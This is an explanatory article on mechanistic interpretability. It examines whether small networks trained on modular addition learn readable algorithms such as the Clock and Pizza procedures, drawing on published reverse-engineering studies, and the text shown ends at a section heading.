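# Does gradient descent reliably find algorithms that people can read? Evidence from small, fully reverse-engineered networks

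## What does it mean for a trained network to contain a readable algorithm?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights. An automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs on a set of examples. The result is a working system with no written account of how it works. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how such models learn, but not what they learn.

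Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, which means working out the procedure a network follows from its weights and the values it computes (its activations). The most complete results so far come from very small networks trained on tasks such as modular addition, where sums wrap round at a fixed number, as hours do at 12. In several of these networks, researchers found a compact procedure that a person can write down. Some people take this as evidence that gradient descent tends to produce such procedures, perhaps in the largest models too. Judging that claim requires knowing what kind of thing the researchers found and what it would take to find it in other networks.

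### A small network and its training

Take a network that adds two numbers modulo 12. It stores a short list of learned values, called an embedding, for each of the 12 numbers. The embeddings of the two inputs go to a layer of hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies the incoming values by its own weights, adds the products, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without this cut-off, called ReLU, the layers would collapse into one linear formula. The network then computes a score, or logit, for each of the 12 possible answers as a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, and predicts the answer with the highest logit.

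*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineers the best-known network of this kind, which adds two numbers modulo 113. The network has 512 hidden neurons and more than 200,000 weights. It is a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, so it also uses attention to move information between positions in the input. Here, attention moves information from the two numbers to the equals sign, where the network produces its answer. It gives each position a share that depends on the contents, then adds up the contents of all positions in proportion to their shares.

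Gradient descent starts from random weights. A number called the seed fixes the random start, and two runs that differ only in their seed can end in different places. At each step the computer runs the network on its examples and measures the loss, a number that falls as the right answers get higher scores relative to the wrong ones. It then works out how the loss would change with each weight, and moves the weight a little way downhill:

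w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. Weight decay subtracts a further ηλw, so every weight shrinks towards zero unless the gradient of the loss counteracts it. Nanda and colleagues used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, which shrinks the weights by 0.1% per step, and this adds up over 40,000 steps. Training therefore favours solutions that need only small weights.

Researchers train a network on part of the data and keep the rest as test data. For example, addition modulo 12 has 144 input pairs, so a network might train on 50 of them and be tested on the other 94. The network may get every training pair right just by memorizing the answers, but it needs something other than memorization to get every test pair right.

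Sometimes a network fits its training examples early but succeeds on unseen examples only much later, a pattern called grokking. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the blanks of operation tables, with each number shown to the network as an arbitrary symbol. On division modulo 97, with half the table for training, one network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps but took close to a million steps to reach the same level on unseen examples. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, the team discovered this by accident when a member went on holiday and forgot to stop a run.

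On a task of combining shuffles of five objects, Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the number of examples a network needed to generalize, compared with most other changes to training. Their million-step run grokked without it, but the networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without weight decay or some similar restraint. With plenty of training data, the delay disappears and both scores rise together. So grokking is about when a network generalizes. It shows that the network has learned something general, but not whether a person could read what it learned.

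### Three ways to add on a clock face

Addition modulo 12 is a small enough problem to illustrate the alternatives. The simplest is a lookup table with 144 entries, one for each pair of inputs.

The familiar algorithm takes one line: add the numbers, and if the total is 12 or more, subtract 12.

A collection of 29 partial rules would also work. Four of them deal with odd and even (odd plus even gives odd, and so on). Nine do the same for remainders after division by 3. The other sixteen divide the clock face into four blocks of three hours and give a range for the sum for each pair of blocks. For example, any two numbers from the block 0–2 have a sum between 0 and 4. No single rule determines the answer. For 7 + 8, the odd-and-even rule leaves six candidates, the remainder rule cuts these to 3 and 9, and the range rule eliminates 9. A patient person could keep track of 29 such rules. But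 a network might hold hundreds of overlapping rules, each with its own strength and exceptions, and someone who understood every one might still be unable to predict the answer without adding up all their contributions.

All of these give the right answer on all 144 pairs. Test data can expose a table that covers only the training pairs. Power and colleagues' networks, for example, memorised the training examples for the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 but never generalised within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the operation's table. But if a heap of partial rules and a one-line algorithm are both always right, test data cannot distinguish them, and somebody has to look inside the network.

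A procedure counts as a readable algorithm if it passes three tests:

1. It is much shorter than the list of weights.
2. A person can follow it from input to output.
3. It predicts what the network does, including the mistakes.

The full table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries, far fewer than the network has weights, so a readable procedure should be short compared with the table as well as the weights. The rule for modular addition fits on one line at any modulus, while the table grows with the square of the modulus.

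A network's mistakes can help identify its algorithm, because two algorithms can agree on every right answer. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a network that seemed to place numbers on circles and average the two input points. This method should fail when the points lie opposite each other, because their average is then at the centre and indicates no direction. The intact network used several circles, so when one failed, others could still supply the answer. When Zhong and colleagues reduced it to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero on pairs a certain distance apart, which is where averaging should fail. If the network were adding angles instead, there would be no reason for distance to affect its accuracy.

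Real networks also mix the types. In networks that combine shuffles of five objects, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found a general procedure with a memorised lookup table at each end. The first table turns the input symbols into numbers the procedure can use, and the second turns the result back into an answer. It still seems fair to call this a readable algorithm, since the tables have one entry per symbol rather than one per pair. To count as something gradient descent found, the procedure must also belong to the learned weights, because networks of the same design share some computational structure whatever their weights are. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) separates that shared structure from the algorithmic meaning of one particular set of learned weights.

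### How researchers read a procedure off the weights

Reverse-engineering a network usually begins with finding a pattern that is unlikely to arise by chance. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. The weights from simpler curve-detecting neurons to such a neuron are laid out in the shape of its curve. They are positive where the simpler neuron's orientation matches the curve and negative where it is opposed. A pattern like this suggests a procedure but does not show that the network relies on it.

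Researchers can next test the suggested procedure with an equation that certain values inside the network should follow if the procedure is right. They measure how much of the variation in the real values the equation accounts for. For the modulo-113 network, it accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits. That is high, but the other 5% could be noise or a second mechanism that matters on a few inputs.

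Ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network's computation to see whether performance changes, helps test whether an explanation of the network is right. It is most informative when researchers run two checks. Performance should collapse when they remove the parts that the explanation says are essential, and survive when they remove everything else. Chughtai and colleagues ran both checks and found that removing the rest, which was supposedly noise, often improved the network's performance slightly.

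Olah and colleagues went further with their curve detectors. They used their explanation to set all the weights by hand, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. They also proposed, as a standard for such explanations, that anyone who understands a circuit (some neurons and the weights between them that together do one identifiable job) should be able to predict what happens when the weights change. But they reported many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. It is hard to decide how much such unexplained weights count against an explanation, and researchers have since devised formal tests for this. One of them, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much of a network's success still looks like coincidence.

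### Where the question came from

*Zoom In* also proposes universality, the hypothesis behind much of the later argument: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A feature is a property of the input to which some part of the network responds, such as a curve.) This is the last of the paper's three claims about neural networks, all of which it calls speculative. The paper reports curve detectors in several image networks but describes this evidence as anecdotal. It argues that researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features if universality held, but would have to study a few important models one at a time if it mostly failed.

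Modular addition was a cleaner test case. In 2022 Neel Nanda posted *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, which presented a reverse-engineered addition network as a proof of concept for the view that networks "learn interpretable algorithms". The paper with Chan and others followed in 2023. That same year, Chughtai and colleagues distinguished two versions of universality. Strong universality is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. Weak universality is the claim that they share a family of solutions but differ, more or less arbitrarily, in which of those solutions they use. Their own networks fitted only the weak version. Barez and colleagues make the distinction slightly differently, between shared algorithms and shared internal representations, and reach a similar conclusion for the field as a whole, finding fair support for the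 weak form and less for the strong.

Zhong and colleagues asked whether networks trained on well-understood tasks "reliably rediscover known algorithms". Several studies had suggested that they do, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the answer is sometimes more complicated, even for modular addition.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

"Gradient descent finds readable algorithms" can mean any of the following:

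1. Readable solutions can arise.
2. They arise regularly, across seeds, architectures and tasks.
3. The published descriptions of them are correct and complete.
4. What holds in small networks holds in large ones.

One well-checked network is enough to show that readable solutions can arise. To show that they arise regularly, researchers would have to count the failures as well as the successes. Published successes do not provide that count, because researchers choose which networks to study. In a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda acknowledged that using a small model on a clean algorithmic task made the work "unusually easy". When the Zhong group trained many networks on modular arithmetic, about 40% used some version of the two procedures the group could name, Quanta Magazine reported, and the group had not deciphered the rest. Universality, where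 every network converges on the same solution, would not establish readability either, because that solution might be a collection of partial rules that nobody can follow.

A network can also contain a readable algorithm that researchers have described wrongly or incompletely. Barez and colleagues point out that finding one pathway that contributes to a behaviour does not rule out others. A description may also fail to carry over from one network to another. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) found near-square waves in the input weights of simple ReLU networks trained on modular addition, where earlier work had described smooth sine waves. Researchers can even agree about the weights and still disagree about the algorithm. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025)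 argue that solutions others had counted as distinct algorithms are versions of a single, more abstract one.

Larger networks are harder to reverse-engineer. A small addition network does one job with what Nanda and colleagues call a single circuit, whereas large models use many larger circuits for much harder tasks. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) raises the worry that if small networks can learn unrelated circuits for one task, a language model may hold several of them at once for the same task, though the paper goes on to argue that the circuits in the addition networks are less unrelated than they looked. Even small networks can take a lot of work to understand. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (2023), Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues worked out how a network with one hidden layer and no attention adds modulo a fixed number. In an accompanying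 post, *An interactive introduction to grokking and mechanistic interpretability*, one of them was surprised that this had taken so long, with so many people looking at the problem for 18 months, and was "less sure extracting crisp explanations will be possible" for more complex models.

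## What does a network trained to add modulo 113 compute?

The network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered receives two numbers and an equals sign, and returns a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. In outline, it gives each number a position on a circle, adds the two angles, and scores each possible answer by how close its angle is to the sum. It does this at five frequencies at once and adds up the scores. Nanda and colleagues called this procedure Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues later called it the Clock algorithm.

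Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 3,830 of the 12,769 pairs of numbers (30%) and kept the other 8,939 for testing. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, each a single step using all the training pairs. Each number has an embedding of 128 learned values. Four attention heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism with separate weights, combine the two embeddings before the result goes to the neurons. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, reran the released network and found that it gets all 12,769 pairs right.

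Since accuracy cannot rise above 100%, most of the evidence below is about the loss. The probability of each answer is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The loss on one pair is −ln q, where q is the probability of the right answer. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73. The trained network's average loss on the test pairs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which means that the wrong answers together had a probability of about one in four million on average.

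### Adding by turning round a circle

For a frequency k, the number a sits at angle ωa on the unit circle, where ω = 2πk/113, and has coordinates (cos(ωa), sin(ωa)). The embedding supplies these coordinates. This is the easy part, because the embedding has separate entries for every number, so the cosine and sine waves are no harder to store than any other lists of 113 values.

Next the network needs the position of the sum. It has sines and cosines to work with rather than angles, so it needs the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry:

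cos(ω(a+b)) = cos(ωa)·cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)·sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a+b)) = sin(ωa)·cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)·sin(ωb)

Adding 113 to a number rotates its angle by exactly k full turns, which leaves it in the same place, so these lines give the sum modulo 113 without checking whether the total has reached 113.

The last step compares the sum with each candidate answer c, using another identity:

cos(ω(a+b−c)) = cos(ω(a+b))·cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a+b))·sin(ωc)

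The left-hand side equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c. For a given c, cos(ωc) and sin(ωc) are fixed numbers, so the output weights can hold them, and the whole step is a weighted sum. The network does this for several frequencies and adds the results, which gives the formula at the centre of the paper:

logit(c) ≈ Σ α_k · cos(ω_k(a+b−c))

Here ω_k is the value of ω for frequency k, and α_k is the strength of that frequency.

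The middle step is the hard part because it multiplies quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, and a layer of weights can only scale its inputs and add them. The network gets these products from two other sources.

One is attention. A head gives some share s of its attention to a and nearly all the rest to b (the equals sign gets 0.1% to 0.4%). Nanda and colleagues found that s is close to 0.5 + α(cos ωa − cos ωb), plus a similar term in sines, with each head using a single frequency. This form accounts for 98% to 99% of the variation in the shares. Suppose such a head carries cos ωa from the first position and cos ωb from the second. Leaving the sines aside, its output is

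s·cos ωa + (1−s)·cos ωb = ½(cos ωa + cos ωb) + α(cos ωa − cos ωb)²

and expanding the square gives the product cos ωa·cos ωb, multiplied by −2α.

Only two of the four heads work like this, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two heads' shares for a vary in opposite directions and always add up to about 1. Because these two heads also carry almost the same content, the products cancel, and together the heads only make the embedded waves larger. Nanda and colleagues guess that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these two heads make up for it.

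That leaves three of the network's five frequencies without a product from attention, so theirs must come mostly from the other source, the ReLU neurons. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* gives an example of how a cut-off at zero can multiply:

ReLU(0.5 + cos x + cos y) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695·(cos x + cos y) + 0.43·cos x·cos y

The product term arises only because ReLU's cut-off bends a function that would otherwise be a plain sum. Describing the bent function requires a product term, among others. Nanda had expected attention to do the multiplying and found the use of ReLU very surprising.

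### An example with seven numbers

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, so that the answer is 9 − 7 = 2. At frequency 1 each step round the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The number 4 sits at 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434. The identities give

cosine of the sum: (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223

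sine of the sum: (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

This is the point at 102.9 degrees, the position of the number 2. The middle column of the table shows how it compares with all seven candidates. The next column shows the same comparison at frequency 2, where each step is twice as long.

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
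| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads by only 0.38, because its neighbours 1 and 3 sit close to it on the circle. At frequency 2 those neighbours are further away, and the highest-scoring wrong answers are 5 and 6, which scored low at frequency 1. Only the right answer scores high at both frequencies, so adding the two scores increases its lead to 1.60. The only other distinct frequency modulo 7 is 3. Adding it brings the right answer's score to 3 and every wrong answer's score to exactly −0.5.

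### Why one frequency is not enough

On a circle with 113 positions, the neighbours are much closer. At frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and the numbers on either side of it score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, so the lead is about 0.0015. Choosing another frequency does not increase the lead. Because 113 is prime, another frequency puts the numbers in a different order around the same 113 positions, so different numbers end up next to the right answer but still score about 0.9985. At frequency 14, for instance, they are the numbers 8 away from the right answer, since 8 × 14 = 112, which is one position short of a full turn.

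A network that used one frequency would still choose the right answer every time, because a lead of 0.0015 is enough. But the loss depends on how large the lead is. To put the right answer 10 points ahead with one frequency, the network would have to multiply the wave by about 6,500, and weight decay penalizes large weights.

Nanda and colleagues show that, in the real network, a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency can score low at another. Frequency 14 gives the number 8 away from the correct answer a score of 0.998, but frequency 35 gives it −0.99, so adding the two rules it out. The number 16 away scores high at both frequencies (0.99 and 0.96), but frequency 52 gives it −0.65.

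If all five of the network's frequencies had equal strength, the right answer would score 5 and its closest rival, still the number 16 away, would score about 2.59. Multiplying each wave by only about 4 would now give a lead of 10 points. The real network's frequencies vary somewhat in strength, so these figures show the scale of the effect, not the network's actual logits.

McCracken and colleagues proved that, if the frequencies are random and equally strong, a number of them proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to give the correct answer a comfortable lead. For 113, their bound implies that four random frequencies give a lead of more than 0.4 at least half the time. They also note that networks can learn solutions with a single frequency but rarely do. Such solutions appeared only at the edge of their search over training settings.

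At the other extreme, a network could use all 56 frequencies. At equal strength, they would give the right answer a score of 56 and every wrong answer −0.5, just as the three frequencies gave every wrong answer the same score for modulo 7. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes something close to this in very wide two-layer networks. Each neuron gives certain answers higher scores, depending on its frequency and phase (where its wave starts). As many varied neurons are added together, the total approaches a function that is high at the right answer and flat elsewhere. The paper compares this to majority voting.

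### Waves in the weights

The first sign that the network works with circles was that almost everything in it was periodic. Any list of 113 values is the sum of a constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines, with one cosine and one sine per frequency. The discrete Fourier transform finds how much of each wave the list contains. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embedding, which stores 128 values for each number from 0 to 112, by treating each of the 128 positions as a list of 113 values. The embedding contained substantial amounts of only six frequencies, whereas arbitrary values would have needed all 56 in similar amounts.

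Later parts of the network used five of the six frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which the paper calls the key frequencies. The attention shares and neuron activations were periodic too. The logits, as functions of the inputs a and b, could have contained 12,769 wave components, but only 20 were more than negligible. Those 20 were the four products of a sine or cosine of a with a sine or cosine of b, at each of the five key frequencies.

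A method that looks for waves might find them anywhere, so a comparison helps. *Grokking Modular Arithmetics* (Liu, 2023) provides one using a simpler network, which has no attention and squares each neuron's input where the larger network uses ReLU. After training on modular addition, its weights and neurons showed clear waves. The same plots showed only noise for an untrained network and for one that had memorised a randomly generated operation. So the waves come from learning addition. They don't show which algorithm the network runs, though, because the Pizza algorithm also starts by placing numbers on circles.

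The output weights are stronger evidence. They form a table of 113 rows (one per answer) and 512 columns (one per neuron), so the logits could depend on as many as 113 independent combinations of the neurons. In this network they depend almost entirely on ten, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the table from those ten alone with an error under 0.55% of its size, which means the table has a rank of about ten.

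If the network adds angles, each of the ten combinations should equal the sine or cosine of the sum, times a constant. That is a definite prediction, since the cosine of a sum requires two products with equal and opposite coefficients. For frequency 14 the measured value was

44.6·cos(ωa)·cos(ωb) − 43.6·sin(ωa)·sin(ωb)

which is very nearly 44.1·cos(ω(a+b)). The match was looser at frequency 52, where the coefficients were 60.5 and −65.5. Across the ten combinations, a single term of the predicted form accounted for between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variation. This shows that the sine and cosine of the sum are present in the neurons' activity and that the output weights pick them out. It says much less about how they got there.

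### What a single neuron does

Nanda and colleagues then tried to approximate each neuron's output with a formula made of a constant, the sines and cosines of the two inputs at a single frequency, and products of those sines and cosines. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), such a formula accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. These 433 neurons fall into five groups, one for each key frequency, and the groups stay largely separate in the output weights. The 44 neurons for frequency 14, for example, affect the logits almost entirely through the sine and cosine of that frequency. The network is therefore close to five smaller networks running in parallel, with their outputs added to produce the logits.

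Individual neurons are less tidy than this suggests. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* gives the formula for one of them, which belongs to frequency 42. Writing A and B for the angles of the two inputs and collecting terms, its output is about

109 − 39(cos A + cos B) − 76(sin A + sin B) + 36·sin(A+B) − 24·cos(A+B) + 14·cos(A−B)

The algorithm needs only the terms in A+B, but this neuron also has terms that depend on one input at a time, with the coefficients of 39 and 76, and a term in the difference of the two angles. Someone who studied this neuron alone would have little reason to think that it helps with addition. The sum appears when the output weights combine many neurons, because the single-input terms then cancel.

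### Replacing parts and removing them

To find out whether the network relies on these patterns, Nanda and colleagues changed parts of it and measured the loss again.

The broadest of these tests replaced the network's logits with values from the formula. The network produces 113 logits for each of 12,769 pairs, about 1.44 million values. Nanda and colleagues fitted the formula to them by adjusting only five numbers, the strengths of the five frequencies, and it accounted for 95% of the variation. The replacement reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

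That fall in loss can easily be given too much weight, because the formula is a correct way to add and would give a low loss at sufficient strength whatever the network was doing. The result is informative because the five strengths come from the network's own logits. It shows that the logits contain enough of the predicted pattern to answer every pair without anything else. The 95% figure is better evidence that the pattern makes up most of the network's output.

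Nanda and colleagues also replaced the outputs of the 433 neurons with the fitted formulas. This raised the loss by 3%, to 2.48 × 10⁻⁷, and changed no answers. When they kept only the parts of those formulas that belong to the sine and cosine of the sum, the loss fell to 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, 77% below the original network's. So the other terms, such as the large ones in the example above, contribute nothing useful to the result.

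Removing parts gave the sharpest contrast:

- Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing any one of the other 51 did no harm.
- Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.
- Keeping only the ten combinations of neurons that the output weights use halved the loss, to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.
- Removing those ten and keeping the rest of the neurons' activity raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer equal probability.

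The last result matters most here because the network should have kept some of its ability to add if it had a second method that used the neurons in a different way, and it kept none.

Nanda and colleagues repeated the frequency-removal experiment on four more networks, trained the same way from different random seeds. Each network had its own set of three or four key frequencies.

| Network | Loss as trained | Key frequencies removed | All other frequencies removed |
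|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Seed 2 | 2.10 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Seed 3 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Seed 4 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves five per cent of the variation in the logits unexplained. Fuentes and colleagues got a similar figure with a slightly different measure, on which the five key frequencies explain 96.9%. Removing the unexplained part lowers the loss, so it does not help the network on average. No pair depends on it either, because the formula alone gives the correct answer for every pair.

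The remaining 5% may still contain information about the network. The formula depends only on a+b−c, so it gives the right answer the same lead for every pair of inputs. If the real network gives it a larger lead for some pairs than for others, those differences lie entirely in the 5% that the formula misses. The network also makes no mistakes that could be used to test the explanation.

No single-frequency formula reached 85% for 79 of the neurons. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* describes a cluster of neurons that may include some of these. Neurons in the cluster match no particular frequency and are active for every input. The cut-off at zero therefore never affects them, so they only pass on weighted sums, and Nanda was not sure what use they are to the network. Nanda also could not explain the sixth frequency in the embedding, 31, which the neurons do not use.

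The explanation also leaves out a direct path that carries information to the output without going through the neurons. Cutting this path changes no answers but raises the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. Nanda and colleagues reasonably treat that increase as negligible because the loss is tiny either way, though most of their replacements changed the loss less. The explanation also describes the network at only one point in training. The run continued to 50,000 epochs, and at about 43,000 the network began to give the equals sign a significant share of its attention, for reasons Nanda had not investigated.

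The largest gap between the network and the algorithm is in the middle step, where the algorithm multiplies. Fuentes and colleagues measured this gap by moving one input slightly away from its usual position and tracking the output at each key frequency. Under exact multiplication, moving the input around a tiny circle would move the output around a tiny circle too. In the trained network, the output typically followed an ellipse about 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as it was wide, depending on the frequency. The output went around in the opposite direction at about 1% of the positions tested at frequency 14 and 21% at frequency 42.

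The network never receives such in-between inputs in normal use, so this does not contradict the formula for its answers. But it means the neurons do not perform multiplication in general. They approximate the right products closely enough at the 113 positions that occur, and knowing the algorithm is not enough to predict what they do at other positions.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, put the objection more generally. They say the 2023 analysis describes the neuron layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the layer computes the outputs from the inputs. Later work has revised the account of that step, partly by examining networks from other training runs.

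## Do other training runs on modular addition find the same algorithm?

The network that adds modulo 113 gets the products it needs from attention and from its ReLU neurons. Zhong and colleagues studied what happens when attention cannot supply any. They trained small transformers to add modulo 59 on 80% of the 3,481 pairs, and in some they fixed the attention so that the two numbers always carried equal weight. Model A is their main example of these. Model B has ordinary attention, like the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. Both models place the numbers on circles and add correctly, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that only Model B adds angles. Model A averages points instead, a method they named the Pizza algorithm.

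### How the Pizza algorithm works

A network can average two points without multiplying anything. At a frequency k, with ω = 2πk/59, the point halfway between the points for a and b is

cos(ω(a−b)/2) · ( cos(ω(a+b)/2), sin(ω(a+b)/2) )

The part in brackets is a direction whose angle is half the angle of the sum. The number in front sets the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 1 if a and b are equal and close to 0 if they are on opposite sides of the circle.

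To find the sum, the network has to double that angle. It also has to give the same answer for pairs that have the same sum but average to points on opposite sides of the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 7 + 9 both equal 4, but 1 and 3 average to a point in the direction of 2, while 7 and 9 average to a point in the direction of 8, directly opposite. Each answer therefore corresponds to a line through the centre, and the region nearest to that line is a pair of opposite pizza slices.

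Absolute values solve both problems, and ReLU neurons can easily produce them, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Taking absolute values removes the difference between opposite sides, and it doubles the angle through an approximation:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

This is exact at every multiple of 45 degrees and off by at most 0.17 in between. Applied to the midpoint's coordinates, it gives roughly the cosine of the sum's angle, multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the sine. The output weights then compare the result with each candidate answer, as they do in the Clock algorithm, which gives

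logit(c) ≈ |cos(ω(a−b)/2)| · cos(ω(a+b−c))

The Clock formula is the same without the factor in front. Real networks use more neurons than this recipe needs, which reduces the error. In a related network without attention, Zhong and colleagues traced one circle's calculation through 44 neurons and found that the neurons' combined output closely followed a cosine of the doubled angle.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the midpoint between the points for 5 and 4 is at (−0.56, −0.70), which is 0.90 from the centre at an angle of 231.4 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2, the correct answer. Every logit is 0.90 times what the Clock would give. For 5 + 1, the factor is only 0.22 because the numbers are three steps apart on a circle of seven.

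### Why it needs several circles

The method is weakest for opposite points, because they average to the centre. No two of the 59 points are exactly opposite, since 59 is odd, but the factor is only 0.027 for the pairs that come closest.

Using another frequency helps because it puts the same two numbers a different distance apart. For 5 + 1 modulo 7, the factor is 0.22 at frequency 1 but 0.90 at frequency 2. Model A got 32.8% of pairs right with a single circle and 91.4% when Zhong and colleagues kept three. They found the circles from the embedding's principal components, the directions in which it varies most.

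Model A also has three further circles, each with twice the frequency of one of the main ones. Doubling every angle brings opposite points together, so the pairs that are weakest on a main circle are strongest on its companion. The companion does not even need absolute values. Averaging halves the doubled angles, so the midpoint already lies on the line that points at the sum, and the companion adds

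−cos(ω(a−b)) · cos(ω(a+b−c))

to the logits. This favours the right answer when a and b are nearly opposite and counts against it when they are close together. With all six circles Model A gets every pair right, but the companions matter little by the end of training, and removing them lowers accuracy only to 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the companions help early on and that weight decay later prunes them.

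The best evidence that Model A uses this method comes from its logits. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99.2% of the variation in all the logits, and the Clock formula for about 75%. As the Clock predicts, Model B's accuracy with one circle did not depend on the distance between the inputs. But its logits varied with the sum a+b, which the Clock does not predict, and Zhong and colleagues could only conjecture that this was because the final comparison step was imperfect.

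### Telling the two apart automatically

Examining networks one at a time is slow, so Zhong and colleagues devised two measures that a computer can apply to many.

Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. Each response is a gradient, a list with one number for every embedding value. The measure is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, averaged over a sample of inputs and candidate answers. It is 1 when the gradients always point the same way. A network that uses only the sum of the two embeddings must score 1, since the same change to either one has the same effect. In a network that multiplies them, the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b's, so the gradients differ.

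Distance irrelevance uses only the logits of correct answers. It is the standard deviation of these logits among pairs with the same difference a−b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It would be 0 if the logit depended only on the difference, as in the Pizza formula with its distance factor. Zhong and colleagues found that Pizza networks typically score below 0.4 and Clock networks above it.

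| Measure | Model A (Pizza) | Model B (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

One sentence at the start of the paper's fourth section mistakenly calls Model A the Clock and Model B the Pizza. In the rest of the paper, Model A is the Pizza and Model B is the Clock.

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks that blended fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions. At a width of 128 (the number of values in each embedding), the networks shifted clearly from the Pizza to the Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share to shift. They suggest this is because the neuron layers gain capacity as a network widens, while each attention share remains a single number. Some networks fell between the two algorithms, perhaps because they ran the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

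Ordinary attention does not guarantee a Clock, either. After several tries at a width of 1,024, Zhong and colleagues trained a network with fully ordinary attention that scored 99.5% and 0.156, well inside the Pizza range. So a modest design change can alter the result on both measures while the task and accuracy stay the same.

### Most accurate networks fell outside the analysis

These comparisons cover only networks with circular embeddings. Most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained did not qualify, a result that people quote much less often. Among runs that reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs, the share that qualified was:

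| Layers | Share with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

In some of the others, the embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for future study.

The test's threshold is strict, so the table does not show the share of networks with a readable algorithm. For each of the embedding's four largest principal components, the test measures how much of the variation comes from the main frequency, and the four shares must average at least 99.5%. A network with three perfect waves and a fourth component at 97% would fail. Principal components can also blend two circles of about equal size, which would lower the score even though both circles are intact. The near-square waves that Swaroop found would fail too, since a perfect square wave has only about 81% of its variation in its main frequency.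 The percentages do not show how many networks failed narrowly and how many had nothing like a circle.

Passing is weak evidence of which algorithm a network uses, because Model A and Model B use different ones and both score about 99.8%. The one-layer figure comes from runs with every mixture of fixed and ordinary attention, so it is not the rate for standard transformers. The table does show that the published account of Clocks and Pizzas describes a minority of the accurate networks in this study, and a small minority of the deeper ones.

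### One scheme for all of them?

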